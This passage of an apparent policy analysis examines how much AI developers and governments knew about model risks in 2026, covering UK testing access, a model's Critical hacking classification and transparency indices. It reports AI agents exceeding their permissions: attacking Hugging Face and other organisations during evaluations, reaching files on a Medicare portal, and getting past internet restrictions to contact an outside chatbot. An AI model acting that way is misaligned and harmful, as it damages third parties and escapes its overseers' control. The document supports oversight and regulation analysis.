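A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a UK agency, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to the Telegraph, as cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For at least a few weeks, what Britain could learn about American models depended on US policy, regardless of how risky the models were or how willing their developers were to cooperate.

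The results AISI does obtain can be important. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The report appeared on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. AISI may have told OpenAI much earlier, but most customers had to decide whether to use the model without knowing the result.

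### A developer that admits it is unsure

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It also paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

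This is a fairly pure case of shared ignorance, and every government could know that from August 7. If a government had asked OpenAI for its results that day, OpenAI would have honestly answered that it was not sure. OpenAI needed another 25 days to settle on a classification, close to the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA.

The statement was also more believable than most developers' claims about risk because OpenAI paused its own work, which a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do. But OpenAI may have had a particular reason to be candid, since its agents had attacked another company a few weeks earlier and a second unpleasant surprise would have been damaging.

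Sceptics can reasonably object that OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests and then judged its own safeguards good enough for release. The classification covered only the model's capabilities, so a regulator would still have needed evidence that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI got a clearer result from its internal tests of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, so OpenAI shelved the release it had planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). No regulator had ordered the tests or the delay.

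In this case, the developer had results that a regulator could have used to refuse the release without running its own evaluation. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper on September 28, and it isn't clear whether the government knew earlier.

The case is some evidence that a developer will give up revenue because of a bad result. It is weaker evidence about how developers behave under less scrutiny, because OpenAI was already facing a Senate inquiry and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been unusually risky that month.

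### Breaches that developers discovered late

In three other incidents, models got into real computer systems without permission. The developers had the records of what their models had done, but in each case they took time to realise what had happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 |
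| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic made it public on July 30 |
| An OpenAI agent gained access to files on an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | The Australian government on September 10, the public on September 23 |

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Although OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, it did not notice their attack for a week. METR's investigation, published on August 26, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

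A law requiring OpenAI to disclose what it knew would have revealed nothing about the attack before July 20, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it. Requiring an evaluation before release wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because it took place during such an evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and published a technical report. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

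Anthropic took longer to discover its models' breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) traces them to badly configured evaluations that went back to April. At least one breach had therefore happened by June, when Anthropic and the government were arguing about Fable's safeguards and examining whether a user could trick the model into finding minor software flaws. Apparently neither knew that one of Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation by itself.

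Anthropic halted its outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. No government had demanded the disclosures, so supporters can point out that Anthropic volunteered embarrassing information. Sceptics can reply that a company that takes months to notice a break-in by its own model is in no position to certify that model as safe. Both seem right, because a developer can be honest about what it has found and still be poorly informed.

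In the Australian case, neither OpenAI nor the government knew from June until some time in August that an agent had gained access to the files. OpenAI then knew for between 10 and 40 days before the government did, and began releasing Astra during that time. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Australian officials announced the breach on September 23, so the government kept the information from the public for almost two weeks.

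OpenAI may have needed part of August to work out which agent was involved and what it had seen. A company that reports too early can get important facts wrong. Still, a duty to report within a few days of discovery would probably have shortened the second period, and it would have had very little downside. Europe's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a serious breach of personal data.

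A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first period. To do that, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor what their agents connect to and review the records promptly. In all three incidents, the ignorance came partly from hidden action, since outsiders could not see how carefully the companies were monitoring their models. This ignorance was also much easier to remedy than ignorance about a new model's abilities, because the evidence already existed.

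OpenAI may have become faster at discovering incidents. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by September 25, according to the Press Trust of India. One quick discovery doesn't prove that the monitoring improved, because the record would look the same if other incidents had gone unnoticed.

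### What developers publish

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a group of academic researchers, covers more companies than these cases do. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computation used in training, and what happens when people use their models.

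Part of the fall may reflect a harder survey, because the researchers changed some questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The score also covers many subjects besides danger. IBM's 95 measures openness, and a company could earn a high score by describing a risky model in detail.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025), which looked more directly at safety, found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other four tested without reporting it or did not test at all.

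In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies usually didn't explain why they still considered those models safe. A company may have good reasons that it hasn't written down, but a regulator that receives only the scores could end up in a dispute like the one Anthropic and the government had in June.

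All three reviews date from 2025. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish more since January 2026, so the reviews may understate what companies now disclose.

### What the public cases leave out

Every case described here involves OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps because these two companies have the most capable models, look hardest for problems or report them most openly. Other developers have said much less. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he gave no comparable account of what Meta had found. The lack of a similar list of cases for Google, xAI or the leading Chinese developers is not evidence that their models have caused fewer incidents.

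The cases probably also exaggerate how often developers are as ignorant as regulators, because dangers that developers conceal are less likely to become public. In a hypothetical example, 100 models are dangerous, and the developers of 50 knew and concealed it, while the other 50 developers were surprised. If 80% of the surprises become public but only 10% of the concealed dangers do, outsiders will hear of 40 surprises and 5 concealments. Shared ignorance will then account for almost 90% of the public cases, although it accounts for only half of all cases. Journalists may work harder to expose a cover-up than an accident, which would reduce the bias, but nobody knows by how much.

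The same problem affects the reassuring cases. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and both decisions made the news. If another developer got equally bad results and released its model anyway, the public would see only an ordinary product launch.

Models in which nobody found a danger are almost entirely missing from the record. Some of them are safe, some have dangers that the tests missed, and some were never seriously tested. A regulator would need to know how common each group is to estimate a prior or a detection rate, and news reports about alarming models don't provide that information, however many there are.

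CAISI could fill part of this gap without revealing anything about a particular model. It could publish how many evaluations it has completed, how many found a serious danger, and in how many of those the developer already knew about the danger. It has published only the number of completed evaluations.
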